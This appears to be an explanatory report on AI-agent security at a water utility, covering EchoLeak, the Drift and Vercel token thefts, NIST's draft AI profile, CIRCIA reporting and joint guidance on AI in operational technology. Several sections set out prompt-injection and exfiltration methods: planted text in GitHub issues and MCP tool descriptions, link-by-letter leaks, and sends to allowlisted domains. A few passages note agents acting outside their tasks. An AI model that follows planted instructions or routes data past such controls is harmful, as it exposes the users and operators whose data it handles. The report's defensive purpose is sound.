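EchoLeak was a researchers' demonstration with no known victims, and *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists 14 earlier demonstrations against commercial assistants, starting with ChatGPT in April 2023. Reddy and Gujral therefore go too far in calling EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection used to take data from a working commercial system. EchoLeak's advance was that the employee did not have to click on anything. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a similar Copilot flaw, reported in February 2024 and fixed that July, in which the stolen data left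 only if the user clicked a link.

### Salesloft Drift: stolen tokens and no prompt injection

In August 2025 thieves took data from hundreds of companies through an AI chatbot called Drift, without using prompt injection. The sales-software company Salesloft had bought Drift the year before, according to The Record. Companies put the chatbot on their websites to talk to potential customers and typically connected it to Salesforce, the online service where they keep customer records. Drift's systems therefore held access tokens for many companies' Salesforce accounts.

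From March to June 2025, intruders had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a site where programmers store code. They downloaded code, added a guest user and explored the Salesloft and Drift systems. They then entered Drift's cloud environment and took the customers' tokens, according to Salesloft's account of the investigation, reported by SecurityWeek. CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had not explained how the intruders got into its GitHub account.

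*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports Google's investigators' finding that between 8 and 18 August thieves exported large volumes of Salesforce records, including customer accounts, user lists and support cases. They then searched the records for passwords and for keys to other cloud services. On 9 August they also used Drift's email integration to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

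On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens, and Salesforce removed Drift from its app store. Salesloft's notice that day asked customers to reconnect Drift and Salesforce but did not mention the token theft, according to Krebs on Security (2025). Google published its warning on 26 August. Two days later it widened the warning, advising customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised. Salesforce restored its connection with Salesloft on 7 September.

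CyberScoop reported that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, while The Hacker News (2025) counted 22 companies that had confirmed an impact by September. The number of victims is probably between those figures, since some companies will not have disclosed an impact and others may have lost nothing.

Revoking the tokens ended the thieves' access to Salesforce, but the passwords they had copied could still be used. Larsen and colleagues therefore told customers to search their records for secrets and replace any they found. Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, had not yet seen intrusions that used the stolen secrets, according to Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration*.

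The breach involved no flaw in Salesforce. The tokens were valid, and the customers had approved the connection. A utility that uses a chatbot like Drift to answer public enquiries faces the same risk, however well it trains its staff or hardens its model.

### Connectors that combine badly

Salesloft's customers had to trust one supplier with their tokens, whereas MCP lets users connect tools from many sources. Willison thinks this is dangerous because tools that are safe on their own can be unsafe together, and no single supplier can see which tools a user has combined.

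His example is the MCP server that GitHub publishes. Anyone can file an issue (a comment or bug report) on a public GitHub project, so an attacker could file one containing planted instructions and wait for a programmer's assistant to read it. The assistant could then use the programmer's access to open private projects and copy their contents into a proposed change to a public one. The assistant needs only this one server to read the attacker's text, access the private data and make that data public.

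A malicious MCP server can copy any data that passes through it. The attacker also writes the server's tool descriptions, which enter the model's context, so planted instructions can reach the model before it reads any email. Willison cites a researcher who reported that text hidden in MCP servers or documentation could make Antigravity, Google's programming tool, leak data through an image URL. Google told the researcher that the behaviour was intended, although its bug-report page lists data theft by prompt injection among the known issues it is working to fix.

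Suppose one of the utility's engineers connects a weather service to the maintenance assistant, so that crews don't dig in heavy rain. If the service accepts a place name as free text, the assistant can send it anything, including plant records. The model also reads the service's replies, which come from outside the utility. A reviewer who assessed the weather service and the plant records separately would see only a harmless forecast and an internal database. The utility therefore has to reassess the whole assistant every time someone adds a tool.

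### The cases of 2026

The most serious confirmed case of the year also involved a stolen token. Vercel, a web hosting company, disclosed on 19 April 2026 that an intruder got in through Context.ai, an AI tool one of its employees used. Vercel was not a Context.ai customer. The employee had signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions, according to a Context.ai statement quoted by The Hacker News (2026). Someone broke into Context.ai's cloud systems, apparently took the employee's token, and used it to enter Vercel's Google Workspace.

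According to Vercel's statement in Guardz's *Vercel Data Breach Driven by OAuth Compromise*, the intruder took over the employee's account and reached some of Vercel's internal environments, including stored settings that Vercel had not marked as sensitive. Such settings often contain keys to other services. A seller offered data said to be Vercel's for $2 million, but Trend Micro lists that claim as unverified. Trend Micro also notes a single report that OpenAI warned a Vercel customer about a leaked key on 10 April, nine days before Vercel's announcement.

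IT Brief New Zealand reports that grants like this one often stay active long after people have forgotten making them, and that central security teams seldom see them. An operator should therefore first list the outside applications that already hold tokens for its accounts. Administrators can also require approval before an employee connects a new application.

In prompt injection cases, researchers usually found the flaw before any known theft. In May 2026, researchers showed that Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could leak links to a user's stored files. It could email the user without asking permission, and the links leaked when the user opened a message containing an externally hosted image. In July, Ayush Paul got the ordinary Claude chat assistant to reveal a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic had barred Claude from building web addresses, so Paul set up a site with a link for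 each letter, and Claude spelled out the answers by following the links. Anthropic has since blocked this method.

In August, Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools for attacking AI agents with indirect prompt injection. For now, the confirmed losses are a better reason to secure tokens than to buy another prompt filter.

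### Keeping three capabilities apart

In June 2025, Willison advised users never to let an AI assistant combine access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker could have written, and the ability to communicate with the outside world. He calls this dangerous combination the "lethal trifecta". The rule works without detecting the planted text, because an attacker cannot steal private data through an assistant that lacks any one of the three.

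Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published that October, turned this into a limit for developers. Until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- it processes untrustworthy input
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should run only under supervision, and Meta suggests approval by a person or another reliable check. A session here means one continuous context, so starting a new one removes any planted text.

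Willison's rule is about data theft. Meta's third property is wider because it also covers an agent that does damage without sending anything out, such as by creating a false work order. That makes Meta's version more useful for a utility. However, someone has to decide which systems count as sensitive, and a work-order system can look like office paperwork even though crews close valves because of it.

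A new session also gives no protection if planted text carries over from the old one, as when the assistant copies a contractor's wording into a work order that a later session reads. Meta presents the rule as an addition to least privilege and warns that it doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges.

### Which permission keeps the utility's data inside

Suppose the utility has also let its assistant reply to contractors by email. An attacker who has taken over a contractor's mailbox sends an enquiry containing instructions for the assistant. When the planner asks the assistant to deal with the morning's messages, it follows the attacker's instructions, looks up the drawings of a pumping station and puts them in its reply. The table shows what happens if the utility removes one permission and leaves the rest.

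| Permission removed | Can plant records leave? | Can the email cause a false work order? | What planners lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading outside email | No | No | Most of the reason for having the assistant |
| Searching plant records | No, but other emails can | Yes | Part numbers and repair histories |
| Creating work orders | Yes | No | Automatic orders |
| Sending anything outside | No | Yes | Automatic replies |

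Removing the permission to send stops the leak with the least loss of function, since the assistant can still draft a reply for the planner to check and send. The utility's software must also block outside pictures, links and web requests, because in the EchoLeak attack Copilot could not send email on its own and the data left through a picture. If contractors can read work orders on a shared website, data can also leak through the description field.

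Meta also suggests making an email assistant safe by having it read messages only from trusted senders or send messages only to trusted recipients. Neither works here, because the attacker is writing from a trusted contractor's mailbox. A fixed reply would work better. The software could fill in an order number and date from the utility's own system, with no free text from the model.

The false work order still needs a separate safeguard, and a planner's approval is the obvious one.

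### Separate identities and narrow tokens

An assistant that uses the planner's account can open everything she can. McKerchar, who writes for the security company Sophos, points out that a hijacked agent acts with the user's privileges and that the user never sees the attack. A separate identity for the assistant lets the utility give it less access, shut it off without locking her out, and tell its actions from hers in the records.

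An assistant with its own identity can also have too much access. For example, it might give a temporary worker an alarm code from a file he could not open himself. The software should therefore refuse any request unless both the assistant and the person asking are entitled to the result. OpenAI advises companies that such controls have to keep working when an agent makes a mistake.

Narrow permissions limit the damage from a stolen token. If the Context.ai token had covered only the employee's calendar, the thief could have reached only her calendar. Short access-token lifetimes help less than they seem to, because an OAuth service usually also receives a longer-lived refresh token, which it uses to get new access tokens. A thief who copies the refresh token can keep renewing access until someone cancels it. Salesloft and Salesforce had to revoke both kinds of token.

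The utility can also reject a supplier's token unless it comes from the supplier's own servers. Some of the traffic that Larsen and colleagues traced to the Drift thieves came through Tor, a network that hides a user's location, and this rule would have blocked it. It would not stop a thief working inside the supplier's systems.

### People approve by habit

There is now good evidence that human approval becomes less reliable with repetition. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its programming agent approve 97% of permission requests. For a controlled study, the company paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

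Anthropic ran the study to support an automated checker that it sells as part of the product, and the testers had no systems of their own at risk. A planner who knows the pumps may do better than the testers, but one who releases fifty orders a day is in roughly the same position as the testers who did worst.

The automated checker blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands (89%). Human reviewers caught only six of the commands it missed, so using both would have blocked 89.6%. In a separate test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with the checker on. The attackers had prepared those attempts against an older model, and Willison wants more independent confirmation. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked an improved version of the checker with examples designed to defeat it, and 7% got through.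 Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

Approval seems to work better when requests are rarer and larger. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many of those rejections probably reflected taste rather than caution, but they show that people were reading the plans. The utility could release routine orders automatically when the plant's sensors confirm the fault, and send the planner only unconfirmed orders. An order to isolate a healthy pump would then arrive in a short list marked as unusual.

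### Limits on outbound traffic

A list of approved destinations is the usual way to limit where an assistant can send data. Several products that had such a list still leaked data through an address on it.

| Product | Approved destination | Why the data still got out |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, 2025 | A Microsoft Teams service | It would contact any other address on request |
| Salesforce Agentforce, September 2025 | A domain whose registration had expired | Researchers registered it themselves |
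| Google Antigravity, November 2025 | A public site that collects web requests | Anyone can open a collection point there |
| Claude Cowork, January 2026 | Anthropic's own service | The planted text included an attacker's account key, so the files went to that account |

Salesforce had not checked who owned an old domain when securing Agentforce, its AI agent. Anthropic made a different mistake with Claude Cowork, its assistant for office tasks. It knew who owned the destination of the data, but an attacker could have an account there too.

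OpenAI takes a stricter approach with Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that became widely available in June 2026. It uses fixed rules, which planted text cannot override, to limit outbound requests that could transfer data. OpenAI acknowledges that planted text can still distort ChatGPT's answers.

General-purpose assistants need long lists of allowed sites because their users make many kinds of requests. A maintenance assistant has no reason to load external images or browse the web, so the utility's list can be very short or empty.

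### Logs of what the model read

An ordinary log might record that the assistant's account created a work order at 9:14. To find out why, an investigator needs to know which emails and documents were in the model's context. In the EchoLeak attack, text planted in an email kept Copilot from mentioning that email, so only a record made by the surrounding software could have linked the email to Copilot's output.

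Some activity never reaches the operator's logs. In the ShadowLeak attack, which researchers reported to OpenAI in June 2025, a planted email could make a ChatGPT research agent connected to a user's Gmail account collect private data from the inbox and send it to an attacker's web address. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August, and there is no public evidence of a campaign against real victims. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* explains that the agent's request left from OpenAI's servers, so the user's company could miss it when monitoring its own browsers and office computers. A utility that rents a hosted agent therefore needs a contract that gives it access to the supplier's logs.

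In the Drift case, the thieves deleted the jobs they had run, but the Salesforce logs survived, and customers could use them to see what data had been stolen. However, a full log of what the model read is another copy of the plant's sensitive documents, so it needs its own access list and a deletion date.

### What narrow permissions cost

The commercial objection is that an assistant with few permissions is hardly worth buying, and there is some evidence for it. Anthropic reports that business users who let the checker replace manual approvals complete about 25% more code changes, but keener users may have switched first, so the setting may not explain all of the difference. The company also found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permission checks or told the program to stop asking about commands. People will turn off a control that annoys them enough, so the utility's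 administrators should set such controls centrally.

Removing some permissions limits an assistant more than removing others. Willison considers outbound communication the easiest to restrict without making an assistant much less useful. Meta also allows an agent to change its permissions partway through a task. For example, it could browse the web without access to private data, then lose the ability to communicate externally before it opens internal files. The software has to make that change irreversible.

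Meta concedes that its rule is hard to apply to processes that run in the background, where asking a person for approval is disruptive or ineffective. A utility might want an assistant that reads overnight messages, decides which repairs are urgent and sends crews out before the planners arrive. Narrow permissions would remove most of the assistant's value, but without them a planted email could cause it to send a crew to the wrong valve before anyone at the utility could question the order.

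## From December 2025: extending the NIST Cybersecurity Framework

A manager who limits what the maintenance assistant can do will probably have to justify this to a regulator, an insurer or the utility's board. Many operators use the terms of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework in such discussions. Version 2.0 came out in February 2024, when few operators had connected a language model to their systems, and NIST has been working on a supplement for AI since 2025.

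### How version 2.0 works

The framework has six functions, divided into 22 categories and 106 subcategories. Each subcategory has a code and a short statement of an outcome. PR.AA-05, for example, is in the Protect function's category for identity and access. An organisation achieves it by defining access permissions in a policy, enforcing and reviewing them, and following least privilege.

An organisation using the framework describes the outcomes it achieves now and the ones it wants, then plans how to close the gap. NIST calls each description a profile. A community profile does part of this work for a whole sector or technology by suggesting which outcomes matter most and why. Goodwin Procter's *AI Risk Meets Cyber Governance* (2026) notes that the framework is voluntary for most organisations, though customers, investors and regulators tend to think better of those that follow it.

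### The draft profile for AI

NIST published a preliminary draft of a community profile for AI on 16 December 2025. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, take a very broad view of AI that includes chatbots, search engines and software that balances load on a power grid. They assume that the organisation already has a cybersecurity programme and add advice under three focus areas:

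- Secure covers the AI systems an organisation uses, their suppliers, and the data and other systems they rely on.
- Defend covers the use of AI in an organisation's own cyber defence, such as sorting security alerts.
- Thwart covers attackers who use AI.

Prompt injection, weight theft, tampered models and insecure integrations all come under Secure.

The draft has a table for each function, with a row for each subcategory. Each row gives general advice, then a priority and specific considerations for each focus area. Priority 1 is high, 2 is moderate and 3 is "foundational", which Megas and colleagues say does not mean low. They describe the ratings as subjective and expect organisations to adjust them.

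PR.AA-05 has a priority of 1 under both Secure and Thwart. The general advice is to give AI systems their own permissions, separate from those of people and other software, and to grant an AI agent only the permissions its role requires. Under Secure, Megas and colleagues add that AI systems can interact in unpredictable ways and may need new access policies. Under Thwart, they advise applying ordinary access controls rigorously, because attackers may use AI to obtain credentials.

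### What the draft offers on each hazard

The Govern and Identify functions contain 52 of the 106 subcategories. For 28 of those 52, the advice under Secure is that "standard cybersecurity practices apply", sometimes with a sentence on why the outcome still matters. That is reasonable for a hardware inventory but less helpful for subcategories where AI changes what an operator has to do.

Some of the most specific advice is about integrations. Megas and colleagues recommend giving an AI system its own identity and credentials so that staff can trace its actions (PR.AA-01, priority 1). They also suggest sorting network traffic into four groups: traffic from employees, ordinary automated processes, AI tools, and outside sources (ID.AM-03, priority 1). A utility that sorted its traffic this way could notice its AI assistant contacting an unfamiliar address, unless the request came from the supplier's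 servers.

Under PR.AA-02, Megas and colleagues rightly observe that a language model or agent may reach data and tools its user could not. They recommend cryptographic signing and mutual authentication, which prove that a request came from the genuine assistant. This is only a partial remedy, because neither measure would have stopped EchoLeak, in which the genuine assistant acted on an outsider's instructions.

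Only two of the 52 rows name prompt injection. In one, Megas and colleagues advise leaders to agree in advance how to respond to it, and in the other, they advise security staff to follow academic journals, where new techniques often appear first. Two other rows, both with a priority of 1, cover the hazard more broadly, advising staff to record "adversarial input" as a new class of vulnerability and to consider that someone might manipulate a model into running code. An operator can follow all this advice without learning that filters fail against persistent attackers, or that an assistant that has read a contractor's email should no longer be able to create work orders.

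The references support the same conclusion. Megas and colleagues often cite OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, for its list of the ten main risks of language-model applications. In the Govern and Identify tables, they cite only the third item, supply chain, and not the first, prompt injection.

The advice on the origin of models and data is more detailed. Megas and colleagues recommend giving the origin of data as much weight as the origin of software and hardware, and examining a supplier's training and evaluation methods before signing a contract. Under ID.AM-07, a priority 1 item, they advise recording where datasets came from, because unexpected changes may indicate poisoning. This suits a utility that trains a model on its own maintenance reports, but one that rents a commercial model has little power to make the supplier disclose its training data.

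Megas and colleagues state that AI does not change the methods for checking the authenticity and integrity of hardware and software (ID.RA-09). That is true for checking whether a file is the one its publisher released, but a signature cannot show whether the model inside is sound.

No row under Govern or Identify mentions the theft of model weights. The closest entries mention data leakage and model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs training data from a model's answers. The framework's general data-security outcomes, which cover data in storage, in transit and in use, also apply to a file of weights. They suit a utility protecting a small tuned model, but an operator that hosts a supplier's valuable model needs to know which attackers its defences should stop, which RAND's security levels address directly.

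Some of the most useful advice is under Defend, which is the wrong column for most readers. A utility that uses AI for maintenance but not for cyber defence might reasonably skip that column. Under Secure, Megas and colleagues say that standard practices apply to software inventories and warn that embedded AI can be hard to spot. Under Defend, they list what the inventory should contain, including models, access keys, agents, integrations and permissions. There they also advise organisations to agree on a response to prompt injection, test third-party AI products with simulated attacks before adopting them, and make vendors disclose the scope of a model and its data.

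### The assistant under the six functions

The table takes one outcome from each function and applies it to the utility's assistant. The steps for Govern, Identify and Protect follow the draft's advice. The other steps apply the framework's general outcomes, together with the draft's suggestions for AI incident plans, which include reducing the model's access, using logs to find the cause, and restoring an earlier version of the model.

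| Function | Outcome | What the utility does |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | People know their security responsibilities (GV.RR-02) | Makes the maintenance manager answerable for the assistant's actions |
| Identify | The organisation keeps an inventory of software and services (ID.AM-02) | Lists the assistant, its model version, its integrations and their permissions |
| Protect | Permissions follow least privilege (PR.AA-05) | Gives the assistant its own account, which can draft work orders but not release them |
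| Detect | Staff monitor software for harmful events (DE.CM-09) | Sets an alert for failed tool requests and for orders that no sensor reading supports |
| Respond | Staff contain incidents (RS.MI-01) | Disconnects the assistant from email and keeps the record of what it read |
| Recover | Staff check backups before restoring from them (RC.RP-03) | Cancels false orders, checks plant records for changes and restores an approved model version |

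A second utility could claim every outcome in the table with much weaker controls, for example by letting its assistant release orders and monitoring it through a monthly report. The outcomes set no minimum, so an assessor comparing the two utilities would have to judge whether each measure was good enough.

### Controls for AI systems

NIST publishes more exact requirements in Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of security and privacy controls that US federal agencies must use and other organisations may adopt. Unlike an outcome, a control specifies an action that an organisation takes and an assessor can check. The control for least privilege is AC-6, whose optional additions include reviewing privileges at a stated interval and logging the use of privileged functions. The organisation fills in details such as the interval.

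The draft profile already lists 800-53 controls beside each subcategory, but Megas and colleagues copied them from NIST's existing cross-reference between the Cybersecurity Framework and 800-53, so the list is the same whether or not the system contains an AI model.

A companion project, Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS), is meant to adapt the controls themselves. An overlay selects controls from the catalogue for a particular situation, fills in their details and adds guidance. Megas and colleagues name these use cases:

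- adapting and using generative AI, which would suit a language model that the utility trains further on its maintenance reports
- using and fine-tuning predictive AI, which would suit the model that ranks alarms
- using AI agents, either singly or in groups, which would suit the maintenance assistant.

An overlay for agents could, for example, require a permissions review whenever someone adds a tool such as the weather service. An assessor could check compliance against the utility's change records.

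Some controls, such as SI-10, will be harder to adapt. SI-10 requires a system to check that its inputs are valid, which works well when a programmer can define a valid input, such as a date or a number within a range. A programmer can't define a valid contractor's email this way, because the planted instruction and the legitimate request are both ordinary English. An overlay could direct operators to take only the pump number and date from the email and check each against plant records, but the system still could not validate the email as a whole.

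In December 2025 NIST was still developing the overlays. It promised an update at a workshop on 14 January 2026, where participants would also discuss the profile.

### Comments on the draft

NIST accepted written comments until 30 January 2026. On its project page, *Cyber SI Profile*, it thanks commenters but does not summarise their comments or its replies. The draft is better evidence of what NIST considered unfinished. Megas and colleagues asked reviewers whether the three focus areas should stay side by side, whether a spreadsheet would be easier to use than printed tables, and whether the advice left significant gaps. The draft had no glossary yet, and many Thwart entries carried a note that AI-specific references were still to come.

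NIST then held three online working sessions, on 28 April, 5 May and 12 May 2026, about changes to the profile's contents, extending its technical content, and its usability. The last two topics match the questions about gaps and format, and suggest that NIST thought the draft needed more technical detail and a more convenient form. The session titles do not show which changes NIST accepted.

Splitting the focus areas into separate documents would give each reader a shorter profile, but even more operators would miss the inventory advice in Defend unless NIST first copied it into Secure.

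### The present status and the new name

Collins (2025) reported in *NIST Releases Draft AI Cybersecurity Framework for Public Comment* that NIST planned to publish the next version, the initial public draft, in 2026. In mid-November 2026 the project page still gave the status as "Reviewing Comments" and listed no newer draft. Megas and colleagues had warned that significant changes were possible, so an operator can use the December 2025 text as a checklist but should not write its codes and priority ratings into a long-term contract.

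By then NIST had renamed the project the "Cyber SI Profile", with "SI" short for "super intelligence". The change follows the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order President Trump signed on 29 September 2026. It directs federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law allows. The order's stated reason is that the older term understates what the technology can do, according to the text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*.

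The new name does not narrow the profile to exceptionally powerful systems. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports that the order gives the new term the same coverage as the existing legal definition of AI. Agencies need not change earlier documents, so the draft keeps its original title while the page about it uses the new name. Operators looking for NIST guidance should search for both terms.

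### Extending a framework or writing a new one

One practical reason to extend the framework is that operators' security staff already use its categories to report to managers and plan their budgets. Collins quotes Barbara Cuthill, who co-wrote the draft, as hoping that it would help organisations "augment what they are already doing". Laws that name the framework, as Australia's does, can also take in new advice without an amendment. Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* suggests that regulators and plaintiffs may come to treat the profile as a benchmark for reasonable care, even though it is voluntary.

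Actual losses also support extending the framework. The thieves in the Drift and Vercel cases used stolen access tokens, a risk the framework's outcomes on suppliers, credentials and permissions already covered. A separate AI framework might have encouraged companies to put an AI committee in charge of the chatbot while nobody reviewed its tokens.

Critics of extending the framework can argue that its old categories fit new kinds of failure poorly. The advice on prompt injection is spread over several rows and columns, so readers must piece it together. Many outcomes also assume that a tested safeguard will keep working the same way, which is untrue of a filter that stops 99% of attacks. The outcomes set no minimum level of security, which is why RAND wrote fixed levels for model weights.

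NIST's own work on incident response gives this objection some support. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes a report on a workshop with more than 400 participants. The report warns that response procedures written for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete" when an AI system is involved, partly because automated attacks and agent failures can develop faster than people can react. Ordinary incident procedures also start from a breach, but an AI system can cause harm through a wrong decision even if nobody has broken into it.

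NIST plans to deal with this mostly by extending its existing guidance. It intends to revise SP 800-61, its main guide to incident response, adding a part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and possibly a second part on misuse and malfunction. It also plans a separate document on highly capable agents that act outside their assigned task during training and evaluation, because that subject doesn't fit naturally in the existing guide.

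That division of labour seems right for operators as well. Utilities should keep using the framework to record who is responsible for an assistant, what it connects to and who supplies it. The framework cannot also show engineers how to separate untrusted text from a work-order system. For that, operators need a short set of design rules and testable controls, which the overlays might supply. The strongest argument for a new framework is the lack of a minimum standard, but NIST could not set one by writing a new framework, because it has no power to make most companies comply. Legislators and regulators would have to set it.

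NIST has been slow to extend the framework, however. It published its concept paper in February 2025 and its preliminary draft ten months later, and had not published a newer draft by mid-November 2026. During that time, developers replaced their leading models more than once. Such delays would make advice about a particular model's resistance to attack out of date before publication, though advice about inventories and permissions can remain useful.

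### Whether an operator would have to report an attack

The profile is voluntary, but US operators will soon have a legal duty to report serious cyber incidents. Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in March 2022 and left the details to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which proposed a rule in April 2024. Hunton's *CISA Plans to Finalize Cyber Incident Reporting Regulations in September 2026* (2026) reports that CISA missed the legal deadline of October 2025 and its own target of May 2026. CISA later missed the September target as well.

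CISA sent its final rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026. The review was still under way on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026), and the effective date was unknown. Mondaq's *Last Call For Public Comment On DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* notes that the text is not public, so operators can plan only from the 2024 proposal and the Act.

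Under the proposal, an operator would have to report a covered incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it had occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. CISA estimated that the rule would cover about 316,000 organisations in 16 sectors, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). Most exceed the government's size limit for a small business, but some smaller ones, such as certain hospitals, would also be covered.

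National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) describes a two-part test. The event must actually jeopardise, without lawful authority, an information system or the integrity, confidentiality or availability of the information on it. It must also be substantial, which could mean a serious effect on safety, significant disruption to operations, a significant compromise through a third party, or a major loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability.

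The test does not depend on the technique, so a prompt injection could qualify without a specific mention of AI. The table shows how the test would apply to a US water utility large enough to be covered. These are interpretations of the proposal, and the final rule may change them.

| Event | Would the utility have to report it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A planted email produces a false draft order, which a planner deletes | Probably not | The attack had no substantial effect |
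| A false order takes a spare pump out of service for an hour | Probably not | Someone tampered with the records, but the disruption was small |
| A false order cuts off water to part of a town | Almost certainly | The attack disrupted operations and may have endangered people |
| The assistant sends an attacker the drawings of several pumping stations | Probably | The loss of confidentiality is likely to be substantial |
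| A thief copies a model that the utility trained on plant records | Probably | The model may reveal the same confidential information |
| A thief copies the weights of a model the utility rents | Probably not | The supplier suffered the loss, and may have to report it if the rule covers the supplier |

The requirement that the attacker lack lawful authority could cause disputes. The assistant has permission to create work orders and uses its own account, so the false order looks authorised in the log. But the attacker had no authority to give the assistant instructions, and a rule that ignored this would exempt most prompt injections. Harm without an attacker is a harder case. If the assistant misreads an honest email and cuts off the water, the utility has suffered a malfunction, which the proposal's language fits poorly.

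Failure to detect attacks may limit reporting more than the definition of a reportable incident does. The 72 hours begin when the operator reasonably believes that an incident has occurred. A utility that finds a false work order might blame a clerical mistake and stop investigating. It would discover the attack only if someone checked the logs to see which emails the assistant had read. Megas and colleagues put AI incident plans, which include checking logs in this way, at priority 3 under Secure. The reporting duty is a good reason for a covered utility to give these plans a higher priority.

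Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (2026) reports that the proposal would also require operators to preserve information about a reported incident for two years, and would let CISA issue subpoenas. If a supplier hosts the assistant, the supplier may hold the only record of what the model read and did. A contract that lets the supplier delete that record after 30 days, or take two weeks to hand it over, would leave the utility unable to explain the incident within the deadline.

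## December 2025 to May 2026: joint guidance for industrial control systems and AI agents

NIST's draft profile covers every kind of organisation that uses AI, so it has little advice on equipment that can injure people. Government cyber security agencies published a joint guide on that subject in December 2025 and another on AI agents in May 2026. Both guides are voluntary.

### The levels of an industrial network

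Engineers often describe an industrial network with the Purdue model, which sorts equipment into levels by its distance from the physical process. In CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, dated 3 December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries used the model to show where operators usually put AI.

| Level | At the water utility | Typical use of AI |
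|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, pumps and valves | Supplies data for training models |
| 1: local controllers | The controller that starts a pump when a tank runs low | Small predictive models that spot abnormal readings or balance loads |
| 2: supervision of one process | The screens from which staff run a treatment works | Models that warn operators of early equipment faults |
| 3: supervision of a whole site | The historian, a database of past sensor readings | Models that predict maintenance needs or advise operators |
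| 4 and 5: business networks | Email, billing and work orders | Language models and AI agents |

The predictive models at the lower levels mostly take in numbers, such as pressures and temperatures, and return a number or a category. An attacker cannot take control of one with written instructions, though false readings or poisoned training data can still make its output wrong. Prompt injection is mainly a hazard at levels 4 and 5.

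The utility's maintenance assistant is at level 4. A firewall between the levels can stop it from sending a command to a pump controller, but cannot block a work order, because a crew does the work in person.

### The four principles

The agencies group their advice under four principles:

- Understand AI. Operators should learn its particular risks and train staff to check its output against other evidence, such as a second sensor or the sound of the machine.
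- Consider whether AI suits the job. Operators should first ask whether an established technology would do, then examine the data, the vendors and the fit with old equipment.
- Establish governance and assurance. Senior managers should commit to this work and assign responsibilities, and staff should test a system away from the live plant before using it there.
- Build in oversight and fail-safe practices. Operators should monitor the system, keep people involved in critical decisions and plan for its failure.

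The agencies mention prompt injection only in passing, as an example of a risk specific to AI. They acknowledge that international technical standards for AI mostly suit IT, and that AI systems may not meet the strict safety standards of industrial plants. A supplier's certificate for an office product is therefore poor evidence that the product is safe in a control room.

### Language models and safety decisions

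The guide's firmest advice is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for OT. CISA and its partners use "safety" to mean the physical protection of people and property, as distinct from cyber security. They advise this because AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions alone, and a model can invent a plausible but false answer. These failures can happen without an attacker, so a supplier cannot resolve the concern by showing that its model resists prompt injection.

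Operators still have to work out which decisions need human approval. Setting a chlorine dose clearly does. Isolating a pump for repair is usually routine, but it could be dangerous if the standby pump is already out of service and firefighters need the water pressure. The work order may not mention either condition. A cautious utility would therefore require someone who can see the current state of the plant to approve any order that closes a valve.

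### Data leaving the plant

CISA and its partners distinguish two types of plant data. Engineering records, such as network diagrams, asset lists and control logic, stay useful to an attacker for years. Process readings, such as pressures and flow rates, are usually short-lived, but a model trained on them may retain them for much longer. The agencies advise operators to avoid sharing sensitive data with AI models, especially models hosted by outside companies.

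The utility's assistant would conflict with this advice if a supplier hosted it and it could search pumping-station drawings. The utility could remove the drawings and keep the part numbers and repair histories, which planners need most often.

When data must leave the OT network, the agencies prefer that the network send it out and that the AI have no standing access back in. The utility could copy pump readings to an office server every hour and run its alarm model there. An intruder who took over the model would then have no connection to the controllers.

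### What to ask vendors

Some OT devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection. A device like this can undo the one-way arrangement without anyone at the utility having decided to connect a model to the plant. CISA and its partners suggest that operators use contracts to settle several points:

- which AI features a product contains, and where the models run
- whether the vendor may train models on the operator's data, and where it stores that data
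- whether the product can work on site without a continuous internet connection
- whether the vendor will warn the operator if it finds that the AI may give bad advice or take a wrong action
- when the operator can switch the AI features off.

The off switch is probably the most valuable of these, because the utility can test it before buying instead of trusting the vendor to be honest later. A small utility may have little power to negotiate the rest, but it can still refuse to connect the device to the internet. It should first check that the device works offline.

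### Human oversight and false alarms

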